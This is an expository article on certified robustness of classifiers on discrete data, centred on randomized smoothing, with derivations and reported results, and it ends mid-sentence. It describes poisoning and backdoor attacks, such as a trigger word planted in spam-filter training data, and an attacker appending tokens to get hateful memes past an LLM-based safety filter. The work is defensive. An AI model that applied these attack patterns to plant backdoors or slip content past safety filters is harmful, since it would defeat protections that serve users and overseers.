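# Certified robustness of classifiers on discrete data against evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks

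## Discrete data, three kinds of attack and what a certificate proves

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as marking an email as spam or legitimate, or filing a scientific paper under a field of research. Machine learning builds such a program from labelled examples, and an attacker who can alter the input or the examples can often make it give the wrong answer. Many defences are supported only by experiments. They stop the attacks their designers tried, but attackers then find new ways around them. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) calls these empirical defences and distinguishes them from certified defences, which come with a proof. This proof, called a certificate, covers every change an attacker could make within a stated limit,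 including changes nobody has thought of yet.

Most research on certificates deals with images, treated as lists of real numbers that an attacker can change by tiny amounts. A sentence is a sequence of words from a vocabulary, so the smallest possible change is to replace, insert or delete a whole word. Changes to discrete data are therefore usually measured by the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two sequences of equal length differ (papers also write it as the l0 distance). For example, "The film was not good" and "The film was very good" are at Hamming distance 1. If the attacker instead deletes "not", the lengths no longer match, and the change is measured by the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, which is also 1 here.

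*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) tests its method on Cora-ML, a collection of research papers that contains two other common forms of discrete data. The first is a binary feature vector for each of the 2,810 papers. The vector has 2,879 positions, one for each word of a vocabulary, and a position holds a 1 if the paper's abstract contains that word, as about 50 positions per paper do. The second is the graph of citations between the papers, which a computer can store as a list of 7,981 edges. The same graph can be written as a binary vector with a position for every possible pair of papers, about 3.9 million in all. A position holds a 1 if a citation links the pair, so adding an edge flips a 0 to a 1.

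The obvious way to certify a prediction is to run the classifier on every input that the attacker could produce and see whether the label ever changes. For an input with $d$ positions and $K$ possible values in each, the number of inputs within Hamming distance $r$ is

$$N = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{d}{i}(K-1)^i,$$

because the attacker picks $i$ positions and gives each of them one of $K-1$ other values. Take the word vector of a single Cora-ML paper, with $K = 2$ and $d = 2{,}879$. Allowing one flip gives 2,880 inputs, counting the original, and a laptop gets through those in no time. Two flips give 4.1 million, three give 4 billion, and five give about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$, which would take more than fifty years at a million predictions per second. Text is worse: a twenty-word sentence over a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 19 billion variants within two substitutions. Nor can a search for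 attacks fill the gap. Projected gradient descent, the standard search on images, fits discrete data poorly, as Bojchevski and colleagues note, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

### What the attacker may change

An evasion attack changes the test input but not the trained classifier. For example, a spammer rewrites "free pills" as "complimentary pills", and the filter lets the message through.

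A poisoning attack changes, adds or removes training examples so that the trained classifier misclassifies inputs the attacker never touches. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores emails by their words. The attacker sends spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence. Once the filter has trained on those messages as spam, it gives legitimate emails a higher spam score. An attacker can also change only the labels, for instance by reporting legitimate emails as spam.

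In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the training data and the test input. Suppose the attacker adds a few spam messages to a spam filter's training set, each containing the word "zanzibar" and labelled "legitimate". The filter still works normally on messages without this word, called the trigger, but a later spam message containing it gets through. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) count backdoors as poisoning attacks in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, but the narrower sense of "poisoning" excludes them because it requires the test input to stay clean.

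Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, distinguish the three attacks by four limits on the attacker: how many training examples may change, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. An evasion attacker cannot change any training examples, a poisoning attacker cannot change the test input, and a backdoor attacker can change both. Their attacker can only replace training examples. Liu and colleagues also count additions and deletions, and call the largest harmless number of changes the certified poisoning size.

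In every case the certificate has to hold against a well-informed attacker. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely and can choose a separate manipulation for each test input. They therefore want a pointwise certificate, one for each individual prediction. Earlier guarantees against poisoning bounded the error over the whole test distribution, which doesn't protect a particular person whose loan application the attacker has targeted.

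### Voting under noise

Most of the certificates for large models rest on randomized smoothing. It starts from an ordinary model $f$, the base classifier, and a recipe $\phi$ for adding random noise to an input, for example by replacing each word with a random one with some fixed probability. The vote share of a label $y$ is the probability that the base classifier returns $y$ on a noisy copy of the input:

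$$p_y(x) = \Pr[f(\phi(x)) = y].$$

The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label with the largest vote share. If the base filter labels 93% of the noisy copies of a message as spam, the vote share of "spam" is 0.93 and the smoothed filter returns "spam".

If an attacker changes one word, the original and altered messages still produce many of the same noisy copies, with somewhat different probabilities, so the vote share can fall only by a limited amount. If it stays above one half for every input within distance $r$, the label cannot change for any of them, and the largest $r$ for which this holds is the certified radius. The worst-case fall at a given distance depends only on the noise distribution and the original vote share, but each kind of noise needs its own calculation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the calculation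 for Gaussian noise on continuous inputs. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends it to discrete inputs and attacks limited in Hamming distance.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier on its own. Its strength depends on how the base classifier behaves under noise, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. Liu and colleagues compared two smoothed image classifiers on STL10, a set of small photographs. One used a network trained from scratch, and the other used a network that had first learned general features from 400 million captioned images. Their accuracy without attack was nearly the same, 0.610 and 0.612, but the average certified radius of the correctly classified images rose from 0.625 to 1.482. These radii are continuous distances, but a steadier vote also gives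 a larger radius on discrete data.

The usual measure for a whole test set is certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for at least $r$ changes. If a filter labels 90 of 100 messages correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certificate for at least two substitutions, its certified accuracy at radius 2 is 60%. Some papers instead report the share of all inputs that have a certificate, whether or not the label is correct. If 5 of the filter's 10 errors also have a certificate at radius 2, this share is 65%. Bojchevski and colleagues report it for graphs as the "certified ratio". It is always at least as high as certified accuracy because it also counts certified errors.

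The calculation does not depend on the base classifier's internals, so the certificate is black-box and holds for any model with the same vote shares. This is very convenient for graph neural networks, which label a node partly from its neighbours, because it is hard to prove how information travels through such a network. Earlier certificates for these networks covered only a small class of models, and changes to either the node features or the edges. The certificate from Bojchevski and colleagues covers any graph neural network and both kinds of change.

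Black-box certificates are convenient but can be weaker, because they must hold for the worst model that fits the vote shares. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every change larger than their radius, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed prediction flips. The model in use may be nothing like that classifier, so a missing black-box certificate does not show that an attack exists. A white-box certificate uses the internal structure of a particular kind of model to rule out such cases. Lee and colleagues, for example, get tighter guarantees by using the fact that their base classifier is a decision tree. Rose and Oprea list white-box certificates against poisoning for nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees, support vector machines and graph neural networks, the latest from 2026.

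### Training as part of the function

So far the noise has fallen on the test input, which helps only against evasion. The step to poisoning is short. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that the theory never needs $f$ to be a trained classifier: any function with a label as its output will do. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ a training set and $x$ a test input. Training on $S$ and then predicting the label of $x$ is one function of both,

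$$G(S, x) = A(S)(x),$$

and the designer can add noise to whichever part the attacker might touch.

A spam filter might learn from 1,000 emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate". The labels form a binary vector of length 1,000, and an attacker who flips seven of them produces a vector at Hamming distance 7 from the original. Smoothing defends against this by repeatedly flipping each label at random with a small probability, training a filter on the resulting labels and using it to classify the same email. The share of votes for "spam" estimates the probability that a filter trained this way calls the email spam. If that probability is high enough, no seven flips can overturn the majority. The same argument gives protection against backdoors when noise is added to both $S$ and $x$.

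Each vote requires one prediction when defending against evasion, but a training run when defending against poisoning, unless the model's structure permits a shortcut. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1,000 for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Other methods use no noise and combine the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data.

### Estimating the vote share

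The exact vote share of a large model is out of reach, since it would require a prediction for every possible noisy copy. The practical substitute is to draw $n$ noisy copies and count the $k$ votes for the leading label. The fraction $k/n$ may be too high by luck, so the certificate uses a lower bound $\underline{p}$ from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a statistical method of 1934. For an error probability $\alpha$ fixed in advance, the bound is the solution of

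$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n, \underline{p}) \ge k] = \alpha,$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, p)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials with success probability $p$. If the true vote share were below $\underline{p}$, a count as high as $k$ would turn up with a probability below $\alpha$.

Small samples certify very little. With $\alpha = 0.01$, nine votes out of ten give a lower bound of 0.496 on the true vote share, which is too low for a certificate. A fair coin shows at least nine heads in ten tosses with probability 11/1024, just over 1%, so a true share of one half remains possible. Ninety votes out of a hundred give a bound of about 0.81. A unanimous vote gives $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$, which is always below 1. It is 0.63 for ten votes, 0.955 for a hundred and 0.995 for a thousand. The number of samples therefore limits the radius that any input can reach, however steady the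 base classifier is. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) lists three ways to enlarge the radius, which are a base classifier that copes better with noise, more samples, or a larger $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ needs no extra training or sampling, but it raises the risk of error.

Sampling usually has two stages, as described in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021). A first batch picks the leading label, and a fresh batch bounds its vote share. Using a single batch for both would overestimate the vote share of a label that led by chance. For graphs, Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 samples to pick the label and a million to compute the bound. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML still took under 25 minutes, but the graph and the network are both small. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing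 for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the long running time of prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

A certificate computed from samples holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the noise draws. If the estimated lower bound on the vote share is below the true share, the certificate covers every permitted attack. With probability at most $\alpha$, the bound is too high and the certificate may be false. This probability is not the fraction of attacks that succeed. It applies to each input separately, so over 1,000 test inputs at $\alpha = 0.01$, up to ten bounds on average will be too high, though not every one of these will produce a false certificate.

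A deterministic certificate has no such exception. It requires either computing or bounding the vote share without sampling, or counting every vote in a finite set. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a deterministic certificate for linear classifiers by using a formula to bound the effect of random label flips. Certificates for deep networks under random noise normally still rely on sampling.

### Stable is not the same as correct

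A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same under any attack within set limits, whether or not the prediction is correct. Rose and Oprea define robustness as equality between the prediction on the given data and the prediction on any data within the attacker's limits, without reference to the true label. A filter that calls every email legitimate therefore has an unlimited certified radius on every input. Certified accuracy accounts for this on a test set by counting only certified predictions that match the known labels. The true label of a new email is unknown, so a certified prediction may still be wrong.

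The other limit is that the data at hand may already have been altered, whereas the usual account starts from clean data. The certificate then compares the altered data with clean data that nobody has seen. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that it is still useful, because if the clean graph lies within the certified region around the observed one, both get the same prediction. But if an attacker added five edges to the clean graph, the clean graph is five deletions away from the observed one, so the defender needs a certificate for deletions. This reversal makes no difference under a single limit on Hamming distance, which is the same in both directions. It matters a good deal when additions and deletions have separate limits, since in many applications an attacker can add edges more easily than remove them.

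For poisoning this is the usual situation, because the defender trains on whatever data arrived. If the attacker inserted twenty fake reviews, the defender needs a certificate that covers twenty deletions from the observed training set. It proves that the same procedure would have made the same prediction from the clean set, provided that the attacker inserted no more than twenty reviews. The defender cannot confirm that limit from the observed data and has to assume it.

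## Random replacement of input values: a guarantee in Hamming distance

Lee and colleagues calculate how far the vote share can fall under a very simple noise on discrete inputs when an attacker changes $r$ positions. Each position keeps its value with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes one of the other possible values at random. With $K$ possible values per position, each of the $K-1$ others has probability

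$$\beta = \frac{1-\alpha}{K-1}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is not the error probability of the sampling bound, which is written with the same letter.) The noise acts on each position independently and can be applied to any fixed-length sequence of symbols from a finite set, such as pixels, bits or words. Lee and colleagues give a hand of five playing cards as an example.

### The worst classifier with a given vote share

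Suppose a base classifier labels 95% of the noisy copies of a message $x$ as spam, and an attacker changes one word to produce $\bar{x}$. Among all the classifiers with a vote share of 0.95 at $x$, some would have nearly the same vote share at $\bar{x}$ and others a much lower one. The defender knows only the 0.95, so the safe course is to assume the worst of them:

$$\rho(p) = \min_{\bar{f}\,:\ \Pr[\bar{f}(\phi(x)) = y] = p} \Pr[\bar{f}(\phi(\bar{x})) = y].$$

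The minimum runs over every possible classifier $\bar{f}$, including ones that no training would produce. The real classifier is one of them, so its vote share at $\bar{x}$ is at least $\rho(p)$. If $\rho(p)$ is above one half, the attack does not change the smoothed prediction.

A search over all classifiers sounds hopeless, since a message of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ noisy copies and a classifier could label each of them either way. But only two facts about a noisy copy $z$ matter here, its probability under noise from $x$ and its probability under noise from $\bar{x}$. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio,

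$$\eta(z) = \frac{\Pr[\phi(x) = z]}{\Pr[\phi(\bar{x}) = z]}.$$

Positions that the attacker left alone have the same noise in both cases and cancel out. At a changed position, the ratio gains a factor $\alpha/\beta$ if $z$ has the original value there, a factor $\beta/\alpha$ if it has the attacker's value, and a factor 1 if it has some third value. If $m$ of the changed positions have the original value and $k$ have the attacker's value, then

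$$\eta(z) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{m-k}.$$

With $r$ changes, $m-k$ is a whole number between $-r$ and $r$, so all the noisy copies fall into at most $2r+1$ regions of constant likelihood ratio, however long the input is.

Within a region, it makes no difference which copies a classifier labels as spam, only what fraction of the region's probability they make up. So number the regions from the highest ratio to the lowest, and let $\pi_i$ and $\bar{\pi}_i$ be the probability that noise from $x$ and from $\bar{x}$ lands in region $i$. A classifier is now just a list of fractions $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and the worst one solves

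$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i \bar{\pi}_i\, g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i\, g_i = p.$$

The solution is greedy. Fill the region with the highest ratio completely, then the next one, and go on until the vote share $p$ runs out, which usually happens partway through some region $H$. This gives

$$\rho(p) = \sum_{i<H} \bar{\pi}_i + \frac{1}{\eta_H}\Big(p - \sum_{i<H} \pi_i\Big).$$

No classifier does worse. Suppose a classifier has some spam votes in a region with a low ratio while a region with a higher ratio still has room. Moving a small amount $\epsilon$ of the vote share at $x$ from the first region to the second leaves the total vote share at $x$ unchanged. The vote share at $\bar{x}$ falls, because it loses $\epsilon/\eta_{\text{low}}$ and gains only $\epsilon/\eta_{\text{high}}$, so the original classifier wasn't the worst one.

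This argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, known in statistics since 1933. In the lemma's setting, someone sees a single noisy copy and has to decide whether it came from $x$ or from $\bar{x}$. Among all rules that answer "$x$" with a given probability when the copy came from $x$, the best one answers "$x$" least often when the copy came from $\bar{x}$. That rule answers "$x$" whenever the likelihood ratio of $x$ to $\bar{x}$ is high enough. If the answer "$x$" is replaced with the label "spam", the same rule is the worst-case classifier, because among all classifiers with the given probability of "spam" on noisy copies of $x$, it has the lowest probability of "spam" on noisy copies of $\bar{x}$.

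*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem as a fractional knapsack. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under noise from $x$ and whose value is its probability under noise from $\bar{x}$. The task is to fill a knapsack to exactly the weight $p$ with as little value as possible, cutting an item into pieces if necessary. Adding items in increasing order of value per unit of weight solves it. The paper derives the older Gaussian certificate from the same procedure, so a new kind of noise requires only its own list of likelihood ratios.

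The noise is symmetric, so $\rho$ depends on how many positions the attacker changed, not on which ones or their new values. Because $\rho$ rises with $p$, a lower bound on the vote share from sampling still gives a valid certificate. Certification therefore requires computing, once for each radius $r$, the vote share at which $\rho$ reaches one half, and then comparing each input's vote share with these thresholds.

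### Two flips with $\alpha = 0.8$

Take binary inputs and $\alpha = 0.8$, so that each bit flips with probability 0.2. If the attacker changes one bit, there are two regions. A noisy copy has the original value at that bit with probability 0.8 under noise from $x$ and 0.2 under noise from $\bar{x}$, a ratio of 4. It has the attacker's value with the opposite probabilities, a ratio of 1/4. The worst classifier fills the first region, which uses up 0.8 of its vote share and leaves 0.2 after the attack. Whatever remains goes into the second region, where every 0.01 of vote share before the attack becomes 0.04 after it. The result is

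$$\rho(p) = 0.2 + 4(p - 0.8),$$

which is above one half when $p$ is above 0.875.

Two changed bits give three regions:

| Changed bits with their original value | Probability from $x$ | Probability from $\bar{x}$ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

Filling the first two rows uses 0.96 of the vote share before the attack and gives 0.36 after it. Reaching one half takes another 0.14 after the attack, which requires $0.14/16 = 0.00875$ before the attack in the last row. The threshold is therefore $0.96 + 0.00875 = 0.96875$. The same steps with three bits give 0.9921875.

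A vote share of 0.95 thus certifies one change but not two. After one change, at least $0.2 + 4 \times 0.15 = 0.80$ of the vote remains. After two changes, the share can fall to $0.04 + 0.31 = 0.35$, because the worst classifier fills the first row and puts the remaining 0.31 in the second.

The choice of $\alpha$ is a trade-off. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a vote share of just 0.667 would certify one change, but the base classifier would have to classify messages in which 40% of the bits are wrong.

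### Digits and photographs

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits, with every pixel rounded to black or white. They trained a small neural network on noisy images and estimated each vote share from 100,000 samples. For comparison, they trained the same network with Gaussian noise and used the certificate of Cohen and colleagues. The two certificates can be compared because flipping $r$ bits moves a binary vector by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{r}$, so a Euclidean radius can be converted into a number of flips. They chose $\alpha = 0.8$ because it worked best for the Gaussian certificate on validation data, which if anything favoured that certificate over their own.

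The average certified radius was 3.456 pixels with random replacement and 2.378 with Gaussian noise. The certified accuracies, next to the vote share that random replacement requires, were as follows:

| Changed pixels | Vote share required | Random replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.921 | 0.884 |
| 2 | 0.96875 | 0.774 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 0.9921875 | 0.539 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 0.99275 | 0.524 | 0.252 |
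| 5 | 0.99699 | 0.357 | 0.078 |

The required vote share (second column) hardly rises from three pixels to four, so almost every image certified for three changes is also certified for four (third column). Random replacement still certified 9.7% of the images at seven pixels, while Gaussian noise certified none at six or more.

The second test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and each number has 256 possible values. The radius is how many of these numbers an attacker may change, so recolouring a single pixel can count as three changes. At radius 1 the certified accuracy was 0.538, against 0.372 for Gaussian noise, and at radius 7 it was 0.176 against 0.138. These are small attacks, though the attacker may set the changed numbers to any values.

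With 256 values, the right $\alpha$ is much lower. Without an attack, the smoothed network was correct on 66.6% of the photographs at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 65.0% at $\alpha = 0.4$, but its certified accuracy at radius 1 was only 41.2% at $\alpha = 0.5$, against 53.8% at $\alpha = 0.4$. To be certified for one change, a photograph needs a vote share of 0.898 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.998 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Most noisy copies have either the original value at the changed position, which is very unlikely after the attack, or a third value, which is equally likely before and after. Only the copies with a third value support the prediction against the attack, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ there are barely enough of them to make up half of the vote. For three changes at $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.99999, which even a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples cannot establish, so the certified accuracy drops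 to zero. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the noise replaces four values out of five, yet the network still recognized 52.4% of the photographs, and 17.6% had certificates for seven changes.

Computing the thresholds took less than a second per radius on MNIST but about four days on ImageNet. Bojchevski and colleagues later removed this delay.

### What "tight" means

To measure how much robustness the certificate misses, Lee and colleagues also searched exhaustively through all attacks that flip one or two pixels in the input to the MNIST network. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so this search is feasible for two flips but not for many more. At radius 1, the true accuracy under attack was 0.954 and the certified accuracy was 0.921. At radius 2, the true accuracy was 0.926 and the certified accuracy was 0.774, so about one image in seven was robust to every attack of up to two flips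 but could not be certified.

The paper is still correct to call its certificate tight, because the greedy solution describes an actual classifier, with vote share $p$ at $x$ and exactly $\rho(p)$ at $\bar{x}$. Any higher guarantee based on the vote share alone would be false for that classifier. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) likewise defines a tight certificate as the best one possible from black-box knowledge of the prediction probability. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls the true guarantee of a particular smoothed classifier the "perfect" certificate and studies the difference between this guarantee and what one can prove by querying the model under noise.

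For one flip and a vote share of 0.95, the worst classifier outputs "spam" for every copy in which the changed bit has its original value, and for three quarters of the remaining copies. It therefore relies heavily on the bit that the attacker chose. If the attacker flips a different bit, the worst classifier is a different one that relies on that bit. A network that recognizes digits can't depend this strongly on each of 784 pixels at once, but this can't be inferred from the vote share at $x$.

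The worst-case assumption may not account for the whole gap on MNIST. The certificate requires more than half of the vote, although with ten digits the leading label can stay ahead with less, and Lee and colleagues claim tightness only for two classes. The sampling bound is also slightly below the true vote share. But the gap grows so much between one flip and two that the worst-case assumption is probably the main cause, which is also the paper's explanation.

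If the certificate is already the best possible for an unknown model, only information about the model can improve it. The comparison with Gaussian noise illustrates this. Adding Gaussian noise to a binary vector and then rounding every number back to 0 or 1 is the same as random replacement, with $\alpha = 0.8$ when the standard deviation is about 0.594. The network trained with random replacement can therefore get either certificate. The Gaussian certificate is weaker because it also covers classifiers that use the numbers before rounding, which this network never does. It requires a vote share of 0.954 for one flip instead of 0.875, and its average radius for the same network is 1.799 instead of 3.456.

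A second piece of knowledge, that an ordinary classifier gives each input a single label, improves the bound very little. The greedy solution may have to break this rule by labelling a noisy copy "spam" with a probability between 0 and 1. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that ruling out such fractional labels gives a 0-1 knapsack problem, whose bound is never weaker and sometimes stronger. But the gain is at most the probability of a single noisy copy, which is below $10^{-75}$ for a binary MNIST image at $\alpha = 0.8$. Solving the 0-1 problem can also take exponential time, and the paper's experiments use the fractional version.

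### A tree that can be checked exactly

Knowing the model's full structure helps much more. A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, for example whether bit 17 is set. Each test sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf with a label. Lee and colleagues consider trees on binary inputs that use each feature at most once. Under random replacement, each test sends the input the same way as the original with probability $\alpha$ and the other way with probability $1-\alpha$. The vote share at a node is the average of its two children's vote shares, weighted by these probabilities, so one pass from the leaves to the root gives the exact value without sampling.

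The same kind of pass finds the exact worst attack. Flipping a feature swaps the two weights at the one node that uses it and affects nothing else. For each node and each number of flips, the algorithm records the lowest vote share an attacker could reach there. To combine two children, it tries every way to divide the flips between the left subtree, the right subtree and the node itself. This is dynamic programming, which solves each small subproblem once and reuses the answer.

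For example, let the first two levels of a tree send the input to one of four pairs of features, and let the tree return label 1 if either feature in the pair is 1. Take an input with every feature equal to 1 and $\alpha = 0.8$. Each pair gives label 1 with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, so the vote share is 0.96 as well. For an unknown classifier with that share, two flips could bring it down to 0.36. For this tree, the best the attacker can do is flip both features of the most likely pair, which the input reaches with probability 0.64. The pair's own share drops to 0.36, and the total becomes

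$$0.64 \times 0.36 + 0.36 \times 0.96 = 0.576.$$

The prediction is safe against two flips, and the black-box certificate could not have shown it.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Bace, a dataset of 1,513 molecules sorted into two classes by a biophysical property. A binary vector of 1,024 positions records which chemical substructures each molecule contains. Flipping a single position could always reverse an ordinary decision tree's prediction. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust. On the training molecules, the exact worst-case vote share differed from the black-box bound by an average of 0.358 for one flip and 0.402 for two. These gaps are large on a scale from 0 to 1, and the black-box certificate would fail to certify most of this model's robustness.

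The recursion requires the tree to use each feature only once. A deep network mixes all features at every layer, and no comparable shortcut exists for it.

### Inputs that are part discrete and part continuous

Many real inputs mix discrete and continuous data. A census record contains an occupation and an age, and a social media post may contain a caption and a picture. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness* and earlier work certify one kind of data at a time. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats the counts in network traffic records as continuous because their steps are tiny compared with the noise. It leaves a fully rigorous certificate for mixed features to future work.

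One way out is to use a special type of model. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies models that add up the outputs of many decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The method adds noise only to the numerical features and computes the exact distribution of the sum by dynamic programming. For each categorical feature, it computes the most that a change could shift the sum. It then adds up the largest of these shifts, for as many features as the attacker can change, and subtracts the total. The certificate is deterministic and very quick to compute. A task with about 2,000 images and over 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds. But the method works only because the model is a sum in which each feature has its own separate term.

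*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an arbitrary model, a certificate for one changed word and a certificate for an image shift of a certain size cannot simply be combined into a guarantee against both changes together. With independent noise on the text and the image, the likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the product of a discrete ratio $\eta_1$ and a continuous ratio $\eta_2$. The worst-case classifier accepts a copy when this product is high enough, so a very high ratio in the image can make up for a low one in the text. Two separate thresholds cannot describe the set of accepted copies, and an attacker who splits the effort between text and image can gain more than either certificate allows for.

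The discrete part has a further inconvenience. Its likelihood ratio takes only a few values, so as one lowers the threshold, the accepted vote share rises in jumps and usually skips over the observed $p$. The greedy method deals with this by cutting a region into pieces. Continuous noise makes the cutting unnecessary, since it spreads each jump into a smooth slope. If the image moves by a distance $\epsilon$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, there is exactly one threshold $c$ for which

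$$\sum_{z_1} \Pr[\phi(x_1) = z_1]\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\big(\log \eta_1(z_1) - c\big) + \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) = p.$$

Here $x_1$ is the text, the sum runs over its noisy versions, and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. A computer finds $c$ by repeatedly halving an interval. The worst-case vote share after the attack follows from nearly the same expression:

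$$\sum_{z_1} \Pr[\phi(\bar{x}_1) = z_1]\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\big(\log \eta_1(z_1) - c\big) - \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right).$$

It never rises as $\epsilon$ grows, so it is enough to check the largest permitted shift and take the minimum over the permitted changes to the text. If the text is unchanged, all the $\eta_1$ equal 1 and the formula becomes the Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues. The problem is the one Lee and colleagues solved if only the text changes.

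In the earlier example, the vote share is 0.95 and binary replacement uses $\alpha = 0.8$. If an attacker flips one bit, the vote share is still at least 0.80, and if the attacker instead shifts the image by $1.2\sigma$, it is at least 0.67, so the prediction is certified against either attack alone. Together, they can lower the vote share to 0.44, and the prediction may change.

### The hybrid certificate on census records and memes

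Delattre and colleagues first tried the method with a linear classifier on Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income. With the categorical fields fixed, more than 30% of the records had a correct, certified prediction at a continuous radius of 1.9. When the attacker could also change two categorical fields, no certificate extended beyond a continuous radius of 0.75.

Their main test uses LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that labels a picture and its text together as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 memes from a collection of hateful memes in which the text and the picture are each harmless but the combination is not. One example puts the words "Look how many people love you" with a picture that passes the filter on its own. Certifying text and picture separately is therefore pointless here. The attacker wants the filter to label the pair safe, and may add words at the end of the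 text and shift the picture's pixel values slightly.

On the 100 memes where at least one method gave a useful certificate, smoothing the image alone certified an average radius of 3.99, and smoothing the text alone certified an average of 3.26 added tokens (words or pieces of words). The hybrid method certified an average radius of 3.76 with one added token, and an average of 3.07 added tokens, so protecting against the joint attack reduced these averages only slightly. Against larger joint attacks, with an image radius of 0.5, 38% of the memes had a certificate for three added tokens and almost none had one for five or more.

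The large radii come in good part from the filter's low threshold. The filter flags a meme as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, a threshold taken from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness*, rather than by majority vote. Four unsafe votes out of 10,000 are enough to establish that the share is above this threshold. With $\sigma = 1$, a meme whose noisy copies look unsafe exactly half of the time has an image radius of 3.91 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. Delattre and colleagues describe the low threshold as conservative, and it is reasonable to prefer false alarms to missed attacks in a filter, but the low threshold also means that harmless posts will be flagged more often.

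Attacks that replace words anywhere in the text are much harder to certify. The average certified number of changes was 1.02 for text smoothing alone and 0.33 for the hybrid method. This is partly because the noise makes the filter less accurate. With moderate image noise, the smoothed filter was right on only 34% of the examples when a quarter of all the tokens became random, compared with 94% when the noise fell only on the added tokens. It is also partly because changing one or two words often does make an unsafe meme safe, and in those cases no valid certificate could cover the change.

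Delattre and colleagues also compared their method with MMCert, an earlier certificate for mixed inputs that classifies random subsamples of the words and image patches. When MMCert kept half of the words and half of the patches, it certified none of the 100 memes. They attributed this to the subsampling, which often removes one of the few cues that make the combination hateful. That is plausible, but the average share of unsafe votes was still 0.12, thousands of times the threshold of their own filter. They therefore seem to have held MMCert to a stricter standard than their own filter.

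The hybrid certificate takes less than a second to compute, but running the safety model takes about 500 seconds per meme on an H100, a fast data-centre processor, compared with 156 seconds for images alone. A faster variant reduces this to 44 seconds but gives somewhat smaller guarantees. The certificate is still black-box, so it has the same weakness that the exhaustive search on MNIST revealed. Delattre and colleagues suggest using a limit on how sharply the base model's output can change, which would rule out some of the strange classifiers that the worst-case analysis includes.

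## Sparse data and graphs: separate noise for ones and zeros

Random replacement treats every position alike, so in a sparse graph it can add far more false links than there are real ones. The citation graph of Cora-ML can be stored as a table with a row and a column for each of its 2,810 papers, where a 1 marks a link. Nearly all of the 7.9 million entries are 0. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that if the noise flips each entry with probability 0.01, each paper gains about 28 random neighbours, compared with an average of 6 real ones. A network that labels papers by their neighbours then has very little useful information.

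Yet 1% noise is also too weak to certify much. Certifying one flip requires a vote share of 0.995, and certifying two requires 0.99995, according to the greedy calculation of Lee and colleagues. Word vectors have a milder version of the same problem. A Cora-ML abstract contains about 50 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, so flipping every position with probability 0.1 removes 5 real words and adds 283 false ones on average.

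### Two flip probabilities and two radii

The remedy is to give ones and zeros their own noise. The noise turns a 1 into a 0 with probability $p_-$ and a 0 into a 1 with probability $p_+$:

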